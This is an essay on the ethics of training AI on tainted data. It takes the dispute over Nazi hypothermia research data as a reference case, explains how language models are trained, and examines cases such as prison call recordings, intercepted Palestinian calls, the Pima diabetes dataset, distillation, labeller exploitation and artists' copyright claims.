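# Should AI systems be trained on knowledge produced through unethical means?

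## The dispute over Nazi research data, and how AI models use data

Scientists, survivors and philosophers have argued for decades over whether anyone may use findings that researchers obtained by abusing the people they studied. Nobody can undo the abuse, but some of the findings may be useful. The question now also faces the companies and universities that build artificial intelligence (AI). They train their systems on enormous collections of text, images and records, and some of that material came from people who had no acceptable way to refuse or whom the collectors misled. Data are "tainted", in the sense used here, if producing or acquiring them seriously wronged someone, even if the data are accurate.

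Arguments about tainted data usually start with the freezing experiments that German doctors carried out at the Dachau concentration camp in 1942 and 1943.

### The Dachau experiments

During the Second World War, German airmen who came down in the North Sea were dying of cold, some of them after their rescue. Doctors in Munich had already studied cooling and rewarming in guinea pigs and pigs, and by 1942 the German navy had taken up rapid rewarming as a treatment. The air force wanted results from human beings as well. On 15 August 1942 a professor from Kiel, Ernst Holzlöhner, and two doctors, Finke and Sigmund Rascher, began putting Dachau prisoners into a tank of iced water. The American physiologist Robert Pozos describes the experiments in *Nazi Hypothermia Research*. The tank measured two metres each way, and the water was between 2.3 °C and 12 °C. Some prisoners wore flying suits and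 life jackets; others were naked. The doctors took rectal, skin and sometimes stomach temperatures, listened to the heart through a special stethoscope, and analysed blood and urine. Then they tried to revive the men with hot baths, heated sleeping bags, blankets, massage and drugs, and by forcing women prisoners to lie naked against them.

Holzlöhner later marvelled at how obediently the prisoners jumped into the water. Their obedience was coerced. As Pozos points out, a prisoner who protested faced immediate death, while one who obeyed had some chance of surviving.

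The number of deaths is uncertain. Alexander's post-war report, the main record of the experiments, recorded at least 13 deaths in 107 experiments. Walter Neff, a prisoner who worked as Rascher's assistant, gave much higher numbers in testimony that appears in the Mazal Library's copy of *Nuernberg Military Tribunal, Volume I*. He testified that the doctors carried out 360 to 400 experiments on 280 to 300 people, using many of them two or three times, and that 80 to 90 died. Neff also described two Russian officers who were still conscious after two hours in the water. Rascher refused them an injection, used a pistol to threaten the inmate who tried to give them an anaesthetic, and let them die after at least five hours.

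The doctors wrote up the experiments as science. They reported that the men died at a core temperature of about 24 to 26 °C, that the core kept cooling after a man left the water (which explained the deaths after rescue), and that a bath of 40 to 50 °C rewarmed people best. Holzlöhner presented results to air force doctors at a meeting in Nuremberg in October 1942.

Allied troops found the laboratory destroyed when they reached the camp, but Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, had kept records of the experiments. American soldiers recovered his archive from a cave in Austria. In June 1945 it reached Leo Alexander, a Vienna-born psychiatrist investigating Nazi medical crimes for the US Army. German scientists around Munich had told him that they knew of no experiments on humans. According to Distillations' *Leo Alexander's Unflinching Pursuit* (2020), he called one chart of times to death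 "the briefest and most laconic confession of 7 murders in existence."

*The Treatment of Shock from Prolonged Exposure to Cold, Especially in Water* (Alexander, 1945) describes both the crime and the results. Alexander was a doctor who served the prosecution at Nuremberg, where his report became part of the evidence. He wrote that Rascher "wallowed in blood" but seemed to have settled how to treat people in shock from cold, and he urged the American air-sea rescue services to adopt rapid rewarming in hot water at once. These passages appear in *Can Evil Beget Good?*, a 1988 Los Angeles Times article on the dispute. In 1946 the US government declassified the report and said it hoped the report would benefit American science and industry.

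Scientists then used the data, mostly without comment. In 1946 the physiologist G. W. Molnar used the Dachau figures in a *Journal of the American Medical Association* article estimating how long men survive in the sea. In 1955 doctors at a children's hospital in Washington cited Alexander at length in work on cooling the body for heart surgery, and recommended that researchers look through more captured Nazi documents. The Los Angeles Times, drawing on the bioethics journal *Hastings Center Report*, reported that at least 45 post-war articles, most of them on hypothermia, had used or cited data from Nazi experiments.

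John Hayward, a biologist at the University of Victoria in Canada, was one of the few researchers who explained why they used the Nazi data. He tested survival suits for people on fishing boats. He could not cool volunteers far enough to learn when they would die, so he took the last part of the cooling curve from Rascher's data. He disliked doing it, but in *Scientists use data from Nazi human experiments*, a 1984 NZPA-AP news report, he said of such data that there "will be no other in an ethical world." *Using Nazi Scientific Data* (Martin, 1986), a philosophy paper, examined the Victoria group's choice two years before the question reached a wide public.

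### Robert Pozos and the Minnesota conference

It did so through Pozos, who had founded a hypothermia laboratory in Duluth, Minnesota, in 1977. He had immersed hundreds of consenting volunteers in cold water, but he could not let their temperature fall by more than 2 °C, so doctors treating people near death from cold had to extrapolate. When a colleague sent him Alexander's report, Pozos was horrified, but he also saw that it contained measurements from the range he could not study. He planned to publish an analysis of the report with his own commentary. Cohen writes in *The Ethics Of Using Medical Data From Nazi Experiments* that Arnold Relman, the editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, refused to print it.

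In March 1988 Pozos put the question to Arthur Caplan, who directed the bioethics centre at the University of Minnesota. Caplan had lost relatives in the camps, and at first he recoiled. He then wrote a newspaper column in favour of using the data on certain terms. The column drew many letters from survivors, doctors, Nuremberg prosecutors and soldiers who had liberated Dachau, and almost all the writers had made up their minds.

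That same spring, the US Environmental Protection Agency also had to decide whether to use Nazi data. A consulting firm had used data from Nazi experiments on French prisoners in a draft study of phosgene, a toxic industrial gas. Twenty-two of the agency's scientists wrote to its head, Lee Thomas, to object, and within three days he barred the data from the study.

*Scientists Debate The Use Of Tainted Data From The Nazis* (Sholiton, January 1989) reported that Pozos had put off any decision until a conference could discuss the matter. The conference met at the University of Minnesota from 17 to 19 May 1989. According to *The Meaning of the Holocaust for Bioethics* (Caplan, 1989), Pozos argued that the Dachau research, though cruel, could yield important and perhaps life-saving results that no other source offered. Two survivors of the Auschwitz experiments, Susan Seiler Vigorito and Eva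 Kor, answered that any use of Nazi data was complicity with absolute evil and lent dignity to the crimes. Robert Berger, a survivor who had become a surgeon at Harvard, doubted that the Dachau findings had any scientific validity. The participants reached no consensus. Caplan also pointed out that scientists had been absorbing Nazi findings for four decades and hardly anyone had asked whether they should.

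Pozos himself later moved away from his opening position. In *Nazi Hypothermia Research*, which he wrote for a textbook on military medical ethics more than a decade after the conference, he still defended the data as largely accurate against Berger's criticism, pointing out that Rascher had worked with trained scientists and that the non-fatal cooling curves matched records of American pilots rescued from cold water. But he also thought researchers could have learned most of the same things from animals and from volunteers cooled by two or three degrees, and he concluded that the data "should not be used as any kind of scientific benchmark". He argued that using them that way treats the dead as physiological specimens and reinforces the Nazi idea that some lives are worth less than others.

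His reason for refusing was moral. The word "benchmark" slightly narrows the refusal, since a person can decline to build on a set of measurements and still know what is in them, but the chapter's closing pages come close to rejecting unethically gathered data in general.

### The general question and three answers

The Dachau case raises the general question of whether people may use data that was produced or acquired by seriously wronging others, if they had no part in the wrong.

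Vigorito, Kor and Jay Katz all said that Nazi data should never be used. Katz, a physician who taught at Yale Law School, held that nobody can repudiate an evil and benefit from it at the same time.

Others see no reason not to use the data. Lucien Ballin, who helped find the Nazi records in 1945, told the Los Angeles Times, "The suffering is done--let someone benefit from all the pain." Few people defended this view in print, but for forty years scientists acted in keeping with it, citing the Dachau experiments much as they would have cited any other research.

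The third answer is that people may use such data under certain conditions. In his 1988 column, Caplan proposed that the data should be hard to find, that nobody should credit the Nazi scientists by name, and that anyone who used the findings should explain where they came from. In *How Should We Regard Information Gathered in Nazi Experiments?* (2021), he described his older view as allowing use when there is no other way to save lives or prevent disability or intense suffering. The American Medical Association has since adopted a conditional rule.

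Few disputes over AI training data involve anything near the cruelty of the Dachau experiments. The dispute over the Dachau data is still useful because people had to explain what is wrong with using a finding after the abuse has ended. Some of their reasons may also apply, perhaps less strongly, to lesser wrongs. That depends partly on what it means for a computer to "use" data.

### How developers train an AI model

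The developer of a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, first collects a corpus, the material from which the model will learn. Most of it usually comes from the web, where programs called crawlers copy pages in bulk. The developer then removes duplicates and junk, and adds books, scientific papers and computer code. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The corpus for one pair of 2026 models, which their makers describe in *Think Twice* (2026), contained about 805 billion tokens.

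Training comes next. A model is a very large mathematical function, and its weights are the numbers inside it that determine what it produces. They begin as more or less random values. During training the computer feeds the model a stretch of text from the corpus, and the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The computer then looks at the token that really does come next and calculates an error, or loss:

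L = −log p

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. If p was 0.01, the loss is about 4.6; if p was 0.5, it is about 0.7. Calculus shows, for each weight w, whether raising it slightly would increase or reduce the loss, and the computer moves every weight a small step in the direction that helps:

new w = w − η × (∂L/∂w)

The factor η sets the step size. The model picks up facts, along with grammar and style, because they help predict text, not because anyone writes them in.

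*Closing the Loop* (2026) documents a 2026 training run in which researchers adjusted the model's weights 100,000 times, using about 2.1 million tokens each time. They used about 210 billion tokens in total and repeated none, so the run covered only about 9% of their 2.28-trillion-token corpus. Most of the corpus never affected the weights during that stage. A document's presence in a developer's corpus therefore does not prove that it shaped the model.

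After this first stage, which developers call pre-training, the model can continue any text but is not very good at answering requests. Developers therefore fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. The mechanism is the same, but the material and sometimes the scoring differ. *Closing the Loop*, for instance, describes a second stage, called mid-training, that used about 100 billion tokens of instructions paired with responses and counted only errors in the responses. Tainted data can enter at either stage, and a small set of examples can matter a good deal in fine-tuning.

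### A stored copy and a trained model

Much of the later argument depends on distinguishing the corpus from the model. The corpus is a set of files containing all the original text, which anyone with access can search, while the model is a set of weights. According to figures in *What Survives a Loop?* (2026), GPT-Neo-125M, a small model, has about 125 million weights, and its developers trained it on a corpus of 825 gibibytes. At four bytes per weight, the model takes up half a gigabyte. The corpus is well over a thousand times larger, so the weights cannot contain all of its text.

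The numbers that make up an AI model, called weights, can contain some of its training data. Models sometimes reproduce passages or images from that data almost exactly, which researchers call memorisation. According to Jenner & Block's *US Copyright Office Releases “Pre-Publication Version” of Report on Copyright Issues*, the Office concluded in its report on AI training, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), that weights can count as containing a copy of a work if the model has memorised it, even though nobody could read the work by looking at the numbers.

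The Office also found that developers make several copies earlier in the process. Jones Day's *US Copyright Office Issues Guidance on Generative AI Training* (2025) explains that developers download works, convert them, assemble a dataset, copy it to fast storage, and then make temporary copies as they feed it to the model in batches. A developer can delete all of these files when training ends, and the model will still work. Anyone who has the weights can run or fine-tune it without having seen the corpus.

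### How this differs from citing a study

Hayward took one curve from one report, and he knew whose deaths it recorded. An AI developer takes in millions of documents at once. Even GPT-2, which is small by current standards, was trained on more than eight million, and nobody reads a corpus of that size, so the developer may not know which parts are tainted. A record of provenance would help, showing where the data came from, who collected them, how, and on what terms. Some developers keep part of this record. *ufakzeka-1* (2026), a paper on a small Turkish model, lists the licence of every dataset used and reports that identity numbers, e-mail addresses and phone numbers were masked. But the licence on a web crawl comes from whoever compiled the crawl, and the people who wrote the pages, or who appear in them, may never have heard of it.

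Scientists normally cite the studies they use, which lets readers object, as they did to Pozos. An AI model usually doesn't cite what it learned in training, though some chatbots link to web pages they look up while answering. In 2021 Caplan worried that tainted information silently becomes part of the general body of knowledge and people lose sight of its origin, as ordinarily happens with AI models.

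The two cases also differ commercially. Alexander wrote a government report that anyone could consult, though industry was free to profit from it. Many AI developers sell access to the model itself, and a company may sell a model trained on data that someone else gathered for non-commercial research. The Copyright Office treated that situation as relevant to whether the copying is lawful, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *US Copyright Office Releases Long-Awaited Report on Generative AI Training*.

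Finally, the Dachau experiments were over before any outside scientist saw the results, so no later decision about the data could spare a prisoner. Much of the data collection for AI is still going on. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that copies a large share of the public web, regularly publishes new snapshots, and developers keep using them. The makers of the Turkish model added two from 2026 in their last stage of training. *UltraX* (2026) took ten snapshots from a corpus of about 30 trillion tokens for its experiments. Developers' decisions about which data to accept could therefore affect what collectors gather in future, and from whom.

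## Ways in which training data can be tainted

The Dachau measurements are tainted because the doctors abused people to get them. Few training datasets have a history like that, and a crawler that copies a web page does not obviously hurt anybody. The test of whether producing or acquiring the data seriously wronged someone therefore needs more explanation before we can apply it to real cases.

To wrong people is to treat them in a way they have a right not to be treated, even if it does not hurt them. A clinic that sells a patient's records to a stranger wrongs her even if she never finds out and nothing comes of it. The word "seriously" excludes small discourtesies, such as copying a forum post whose author would have liked to be asked. The boundary is vague, and at least two of the cases below are close to it. The definition says "producing or acquiring" because one person may collect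 records properly and another may later obtain them improperly. Taint applies to particular items, so one stolen diary does not taint the rest of a trillion-token corpus, but a developer who cannot find the diary has to decide whether to use the corpus as a whole.

### Bias, inaccuracy, harmful content and illegality

Critics of AI datasets tend to raise many complaints at once, but any of the problems can occur without the rest. *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2020) surveys these complaints, including unrepresentative samples, misleading labels, racial slurs, missing consent and doubtful legality.

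A dataset is biased if it gives a distorted picture of some group or thing. Paullada and colleagues mention well-known collections of face photographs that contained too few people with darker skin. These collections were biased, but they may not have been tainted, since the photographers may have treated everyone in the pictures well. Repairing bias can also introduce taint. McKee (2023), in *Human Participants in AI Research*, points out that making a system fairer to a marginalised group requires data from vulnerable members of that group, and collecting it puts their privacy and safety at risk.

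Inaccurate data are wrong about their subject, but that alone does not make them tainted. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, allowed only one label per picture, so a photograph of several things could be labelled as an object in the background, which wronged nobody. A recording of a private phone call may be accurate and still tainted. Berger and Pozos disagreed about whether the Dachau figures were any good, but neither doubted that the experiments were crimes.

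Harmful content can hurt the people who see it. ImageNet's categories for people included slurs, and a large part of the collection has since been removed for that reason. But a researcher who pays willing adults to write insults to train a filter gets harmful content without wronging anyone. Harmful content is also tainted when making it was itself an abuse, as with the child abuse images in the image dataset LAION-5B.

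Illegality is the closest of the four to taint, because many laws exist to stop people from wronging one another, so a broken law is a good reason to look for a victim. But there may not be one. Copying a book whose author died without heirs can infringe copyright without seriously wronging anyone. Official permission does not settle the matter either, since the Dachau doctors had the approval of the SS. Laws also differ between countries, while a dataset's history is the same wherever someone downloads it. Whether copying the work of living writers and artists without permission wrongs them is a separate dispute.

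The five cases below each involve a different main kind of wrong, though a dataset can have several. Later arguments about complicity and compensation depend on who the victims are, whether the wrong is still going on, and whether the people who collected the data also built the model. John Hayward could say that he had no part in Rascher's experiments, unlike a company that trains on recordings it collected itself.

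### Recorded prison phone calls

Securus Technologies sells telephone services to American prisons and keeps recordings of prisoners' calls. In 2023 it began using the recordings to build AI models that detect signs of crime. It trained one on seven years of calls from Texas prisons, and by late 2025 it had spent about a year testing a broader one at sites it would not name, according to Prison Phone Justice's *An AI Model from Securus Aims to Expand Phone Call Monitoring* (2025), which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review. The broader model can also examine video calls, text messages and emails, and human agents decide how to respond to anything it flags. Kevin Elder, the company's president, said the aim was to detect when crimes are "being thought about or contemplated".

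Prisoners know from a notice that the company records their calls, but they can refuse only by not talking on the phone. For many of them, the phone is the only way to reach their families, so that is not an acceptable way to refuse and the calls fit the definition of coerced data. Most callers probably had no idea that anyone would train a model on what they said.

Prisons have good reason to record calls. Prisoners can use the phone to arrange smuggling, and people serving a sentence lose some privacy along with their liberty. It is less clear that these reasons also justify training AI on the recordings. A guard who listens for a smuggling plot uses the call for the purpose that justified recording it, but an engineer who uses a man's call to his daughter to build a product uses it for something else. Securus could reply that its model serves the same purpose more efficiently. This reply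 has some force if Securus uses the model only in the prisons whose calls it was trained on, and rather less if the company offers it to other prisons and jails.

The victims include the people prisoners call, who may never have been convicted of anything. The Marshall Project (2025) reported that plaintiffs in several states had sued Securus over the previous five years, alleging that it recorded legally protected calls between prisoners and their lawyers. It also reported that Securus had settled some of the suits. Bianca Tylek, who runs the prisoners' rights group Worth Rises, objected that Securus pays prisoners nothing for their data and charges them for the calls that supply it. In October 2025 the US telecommunications regulator voted to raise the caps on call charges and to let companies pass on the cost of recording and monitoring. Prisoners and their families may therefore pay for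 the surveillance.

Securus still records new calls every day, and it both collects the calls and builds the models. *New AI listens to every prison call to identify speakers* (Stan, 2026) describes an AI product from LEO Technologies that also identifies the speakers on prison calls. *ICE Plans AI Spy Tools Targeting Detainees* (Manríquez, 2026) reports that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that detains migrants, hoped to make voice profiles of tens of thousands of detainees, and of the people they call, from millions of calls already in its archives. The plan, which Kimery (2026) also describes in *ICE seeks voice biometrics to identify detainees, outside callers*, would combine the voices with video and detention records to reconstruct what detainees did. In October 2026 it was still a request for information from possible suppliers, and ICE had not decided how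 long to keep the profiles. If a supplier builds the system, the collector and the builder will be separate parties, unlike at Securus, but the supplier will be working to ICE's order.

### Intercepted Palestinian conversations

*Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* (2025), a +972 Magazine investigation with the Hebrew outlet Local Call and the Guardian, explains why Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence branch, needed intercepted calls to build a language model that understands spoken Arabic. OpenAI had refused to let the unit install OpenAI's model on its closed network. Existing models handled the formal Arabic of newspapers but not spoken dialects, and the web has hardly any everyday conversation in those dialects. The unit already had millions of intercepted conversations. One source said that the army had trained the model on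 100 billion words of Arabic, some of which came from surveillance.

Most of the reporting rests on anonymous sources, but Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an intelligence officer who introduced himself as the project's leader, described the project at a conference in Tel Aviv in 2024. He said that the team had tried to collect "all the data the State of Israel has ever had in Arabic". His account leaves little doubt that the project existed. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the army had put the model to use. The army did not answer specific questions. It said only that professionals oversee its use of technology through a rigorous process that aims at accuracy, and did not address how it got the data.

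Armies intercept communications, and Israel can say that it listens to prevent attacks. That argument is strongest for calls by people it has some reason to suspect. But a security source told the reporters that even a call from someone saying they are waiting outside the school, which has no intelligence value, is "gold" for training a language model. The security argument is therefore weakest for the kind of call that the model's builders wanted in bulk.

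Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch pointed out that the army had taken highly personal information from people under no suspicion to train a tool that might later cast suspicion on people. Sources said that the unit's smaller language models already pick out Palestinians who voice anger at the occupation, and that commanders use the results to choose whom to arrest. Human Rights Watch (2024) had earlier concluded that the Israeli military's tools in Gaza relied on systematic surveillance of all residents, and that Israel had gathered some of the data in ways incompatible with international human rights law.

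The victims are the people on both ends of the calls the unit intercepted. The interception has continued and appears to have grown. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's summary of later Guardian reporting, a newer system lets officers play back the mobile calls of a much larger pool of ordinary civilians. The same army unit intercepts the calls and trains the model, although it also brought in reservists who worked for technology companies.

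### The Pima Indians Diabetes Dataset

Students of machine learning often begin with a table about diabetes. Each of its 768 rows describes a woman aged 21 or over, using eight measurements that include blood glucose, blood pressure and number of pregnancies. The task is to predict which women have the disease. *Digital Natives* (Radin, 2017) traces the data to the Gila River Indian Community, a reservation outside Phoenix, Arizona.

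The Akimel O'odham, or River People, whom scientists have called Pima, farmed with irrigation canals for centuries. In the 1870s and 1880s non-Native farmers dammed and diverted the Gila River upstream, and the community lost its water. Famine followed, and then the government sent canned and processed food as aid. In the early 1900s an anthropologist reported a single case of diabetes among them. By 1990 researchers were reporting that they had the highest recorded rate of type 2 diabetes, the most common form, of any geographically defined population. Members of the tribe blame the loss of their farming and the change in their diet, while scientists have also looked for a genetic cause.

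Government researchers noticed the diabetes in 1963, during a survey of arthritis. From 1965 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) asked every resident aged five or over to attend an examination about every two years. The study was supposed to last ten years but lasted more than forty. For the first three decades it was mainly observational, and the NIH did not fund a large prevention programme there until 1996.

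In 1988, researchers at the NIH and Johns Hopkins University converted some of the patient records into machine-readable form, then trained an early neural network on 576 of the cases and tested it on the other 192. Two years later, Vincent Sigillito of Johns Hopkins's Applied Physics Laboratory gave the dataset to a free public archive at the University of California, Irvine. People tested all sorts of algorithms on it because its size was moderate and its columns were easy to understand. Radin learned of it from a mathematician who was predicting manhole fires in New York and mentioned "Pima" as one of her test datasets. By March 2017, the dataset's page in the archive had nearly 260,000 views.

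The residents had agreed to take part in research on diabetes, but Radin does not mention anyone asking them about other uses of their data. On their home page, the archive's managers thank the "donors" of data, meaning scientists. In a guide for people who work with such datasets, Ciston (2025) warns that a new use can raise consent problems that the dataset's makers never mentioned. Here, the archive's acquisition of the data is more likely to be a source of taint than the original examinations, which participants could in principle decline.

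There is a reasonable case that reusing anonymous measurements to test software is, by itself, a minor wrong, but the community's circumstances make it more serious. The table contains no names, and the study taught doctors a great deal about type 2 diabetes. Participants received medical care and, from the 1990s, $50, a meal and free transport for each examination. But the community had lost its water to settlers, and it depended for health care on the government whose scientists were studying it, so its members were badly placed to bargain over what happened to their records. In 2000 Richard Narcia, the community's lieutenant governor, told the US Senate that it had lost direct control over the treatment of serious diseases affecting its people. In 2009 its council passed an ordinance on health research, and wrote there that researchers had worked in ways that "do not respect the human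 dignity of human subjects".

That is good evidence about research on the reservation, but weaker evidence about this table. Radin links the ordinance partly to the reuse of other Indigenous peoples' tissue samples without consent. She also could not ask the community about the dataset, because its representatives did not reply to her, as was their right. According to *In Consideration of Indigenous Data Sovereignty* (2023), journalists, researchers and charities also reused Indigenous Americans' COVID-19 data without consent, thinking publicity would help, but did harm instead.

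The patient examinations ended long ago, but copies of the table are still spreading. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) lists the original entry in the Irvine archive as no longer available and links to a copy on Kaggle, a website for data scientists. Yildirim (2022) uploaded another copy, *Pima-Indians-Diabetes-Dataset*, to the sharing site OpenML under the label "CC0: Public Domain", which means that users may do what they like with it. The TorchUncertainty software library also has code that fetches the table for its users (*Source code for torch_uncertainty.datasets.classification.tabular.pima_diabetes*). A student who trains on the table today is several steps removed from the NIH and has probably never heard of Gila River.

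### Answers collected through false accounts

Distillation means training one AI model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers routinely do it with their own models. It costs much less than developing the same abilities from scratch, and it is not in itself illegal. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, restrict it in their terms of service when the aim is to build a competitor.

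In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale (*US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, The Next Web, 2026). American accusers also say that Chinese firms used false accounts to get the models' answers. If so, they misled the American companies about who was collecting the data and why, which is deception in the sense used here.

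*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique. They are right, but this defence does not address the alleged use of false accounts to distil models without permission. However, the accusation comes from one side in a commercial and political contest. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington regards distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

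If the accusation is true, the deceived parties are wealthy companies. A company can be the victim of fraud, and its employees have an interest in honest dealing, but they are not dependent in the way a prisoner depends on a telephone. Some readers will also find it hard to sympathise with firms that trained on the open web without asking the people who wrote it. That weakens the firms' standing to complain, but using a false identity is still dishonest. It is doubtful that the wrong is serious enough to count as taint, though a reader who thinks it isn't can still call it a breach of contract or unfair competition. American officials say the practice is continuing, and the firms they accuse of collecting the answers also built models from them.

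### Data labellers

Developers hire workers to make some training data by labelling examples, such as marking which picture shows a cat, which of two answers is better or which passage describes an assault. The model then learns from these labels. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, Billy Perrigo's January 2023 article in *Time*, describes one such project. OpenAI wanted a tool that would recognise toxic text and help keep it out of ChatGPT. It hired Sama, an outsourcing firm, whose employees in Kenya read and labelled passages that described child sexual abuse, murder and torture in detail. They took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, and several told Perrigo that the work had scarred them mentally. Sama ended the work early, in February 2022.

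These workers agreed to the job, which sets the case apart from the prison calls. The charge is exploitation. An employer can exploit people by taking unfair advantage of their weak position, even if they consent and are better off with the job than without it. A defender can say that the pay compared well with other work on offer in Nairobi and that the finished tool protects millions of users from the same material. Low pay alone might not be a serious wrong, but it seems to me to be one when the work predictably damages people's minds and they get too little care afterwards. This judgment is tentative because nobody has set a standard for what such workers are owed.

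McKee reports that researchers still disagree about whether labellers count as research participants, which would entitle them to ethical review and other protections. The Association for Computational Linguistics treats them as a separate category. McKee also used a language model to check papers from two large AI conferences between 2021 and 2023. Among those that had collected original data from people, about 18% reported getting consent and about 25% reported paying the participants. These figures may understate how often researchers did either, since some may not have reported it.

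The Kenyan project ended years ago, but the workers may still live with its effects, and developers elsewhere continue to buy this kind of labour. OpenAI and Sama were separate companies, but OpenAI chose the task and paid for it, so it had far more control over the working conditions than a student has over how the Pima data were collected.

### The Warsaw Ghetto hunger study

In all five cases, the alleged wrongdoer is the person who gathered the data, passed them on or ordered the work. A medical study from 1942 is a test case for the definition because the people who recorded the data were victims themselves.

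After invading Poland, the Germans forced more than 450,000 Jews into a walled district of Warsaw and starved them. Doctors there estimated that people lived on about 800 calories a day, including smuggled food. Although the Germans had forbidden Jews to do research, a group of Jewish doctors under Israel Milejkowski secretly began studying starvation in the ghetto's two hospitals in February 1942, as Fitzpatrick and Rosenberg recount in *Merry Fitzpatrick and Irv Rosenberg rediscover book on starvation in Warsaw Ghetto*. They studied children between six and twelve and adults between twenty and forty, according to Hektoen International (2022). On 22 July German forces destroyed the hospitals and killed or deported the patients and some of the doctors. The surviving doctors met at night in the cemetery buildings to write articles from what was left, and smuggled the manuscript to a sympathiser,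 who buried it. Within a year only a handful of the 23 authors were still alive. Emil Apfelbaum, one of them, helped edit the six remaining articles after the war, and a Jewish relief organisation sent 1,000 copies of a French translation to American libraries and hospitals.

The findings were new, and some still interest specialists. The doctors saw little scurvy or rickets but much bone softening, which suggested that a starving body needs fewer vitamins but still needs minerals. When they gave sugar to badly starved patients, their cells absorbed it quickly, a sign that lack of energy mattered more than lack of any single nutrient. Nobody could ethically repeat the work, because a doctor who finds people in that state today has to feed them.

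The doctors could not have made these observations if the Germans had not starved the ghetto. The hunger study is not tainted on that basis, because the definition covers only data whose production or acquisition wronged someone. The Germans did not starve people to obtain measurements, and the doctors who took the measurements starved nobody. The doctors also wanted others to use their work, both to treat malnutrition and to make the crime known. If data were tainted whenever they depended on a wrong, the hunger study would be as tainted as Rascher's cooling curves, and a coroner's notes on a murder or a survivor's memoir would be too.

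The Jewish doctors' tests on starving patients in a ghetto hospital look closer to ordinary ward observations than to experiments on captives. A strict reader could call the tests coercive because the patients had little room to refuse, but coercion in this sense means taking advantage of someone's inability to refuse, and these doctors were treating the patients with whatever they had while facing the same death. The data would be tainted if a doctor working for the occupiers had taken the same readings in the same wards, because his patients could not have refused him either and he would have belonged to the force that was killing them. The two sets of measurements might be identical, so a developer could tell which was tainted only by knowing who had taken them.

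## Whether training on published work without permission is a wrong

The most common objection to AI training is that developers copied books, pictures and articles without asking the people who made them. Many artists call this theft. Unlike prisoners and their families, who never meant strangers to hear their phone calls, writers and artists published these works and wanted people to see them. If the copying seriously wronged them, most large training corpora contain a great deal of tainted data, and nearly every chatbot and image generator in use was developed using such data. Otherwise, taint is a problem only for particular datasets.

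### Goetze's argument that image generators steal labour

In August 2022 Jason Allen won first place in a fine arts competition at the Colorado State Fair with a picture made largely by Midjourney, a program that produces images from written descriptions. Artists organised protests against such programs. In *AI Art is Theft*, the philosopher Trystan Goetze (2024) identifies three things the protesters might mean by "theft": a heist, plagiarism or the theft of labour.

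An open letter by artists and journalists called the collection of training images "the greatest art heist in history", but Goetze points out that this is literally false, since every artist still has the original. Image generators can help people plagiarize, or claim credit for something that another person made. They occasionally reproduce a training image almost exactly, and users of Stable Diffusion found that adding the name of the Polish artist Greg Rutkowski to their requests gave them better fantasy scenes. Rutkowski and others say that demand for their commissioned work has fallen. But Goetze does not think that plagiarism is the main charge, because near-copies are uncommon and human beginners also imitate the artists they admire.

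Goetze argues that training on artists' work without permission is theft of labour. Marx made a similar charge against employers who pay workers less than their work is worth, but artists never worked for the AI companies, which took what the artists had made. Goetze quotes a digital artist who compared the developers to people who build robots to harvest a farmer's wheat and deliver it to bakers.

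Goetze uses the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke's theory of property to explain why the wheat belongs to the farmer. Locke held that people own themselves and therefore their labour, so when they mix their labour with something they are free to use, the product becomes theirs. Artists work on language, ideas, techniques and old works in the public domain, which no one person owns, so on this theory they own the new works they make. A developer who builds a model from those works without permission is then like a thief who bakes a cake with stolen grain, because both did some work but had no right to the materials they used.

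Artists constantly learn from one another's work, usually without asking, so if using an owned work without permission is theft, most art is theft. Goetze replies that artists who post pictures online expect and accept that other artists will learn from them. Until recently, most did not know that anyone was collecting pictures to train models, so they cannot have accepted that use. He compares them to people who gave Facebook personal details to find their friends, which the company then used to target advertising. He concludes that a developer needs explicit consent, although a fellow artist does not.

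This conclusion depends on what people may do with published work when no custom covers the case. Goetze follows Kai Spiekermann and colleagues, who think that taking information from others is normally impermissible and give the example of someone who secretly copies another person's notes. But notes are private, and an artist who posts a picture publicly has given up much control over who looks at it and why. A critic may study the picture to attack it. Search engines were copying web pages in bulk long before most people knew how they worked. Goetze has shown that the artists did not agree to the training, but he needs a further argument that developers had to get their agreement.

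He also argues that the results are unjust. Locke thought people could take from the common stock only if they left "enough, and as good" for others. Training uses up no pictures, but a generator can draw on billions of images and turn out new ones very fast, while a human artist draws on a few works at a time and produces slowly. Large companies gain, and people who were already badly paid lose, including animators and game artists in East Asia. Jeffrey Katzenberg, co-founder of DreamWorks Animation, has said that AI might replace up to 90% of jobs in animation.

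These losses may well be unjust. But Goetze himself says they would continue even if the companies paid artists royalties. They would also occur if a company trained a generator only on pictures it had bought or that were out of copyright. So the damage to artists' incomes is a reason to regulate or tax image generators, whatever their training data, but it does not make the data tainted.

### Shoemaker's reply

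Anyone who thinks that AI training wrongs creators has to describe a right that would let creators restrict AI training without restricting human learning. Bozenhard (2026), in *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training*, calls this the central challenge of the debate. Shoemaker (2024) argues that copyright should not include any such right.

Shoemaker imagines an artist called David Davidson, who lives on commissions and discovers that Midjourney can imitate him in seconds. Davidson complains that he is losing business, that the company profits from his work without paying, and that he no longer controls what appears in his style. Shoemaker takes the lost business seriously but says it has nothing to do with theft. Power looms made weavers' skills less valuable without taking anything that belonged to them.

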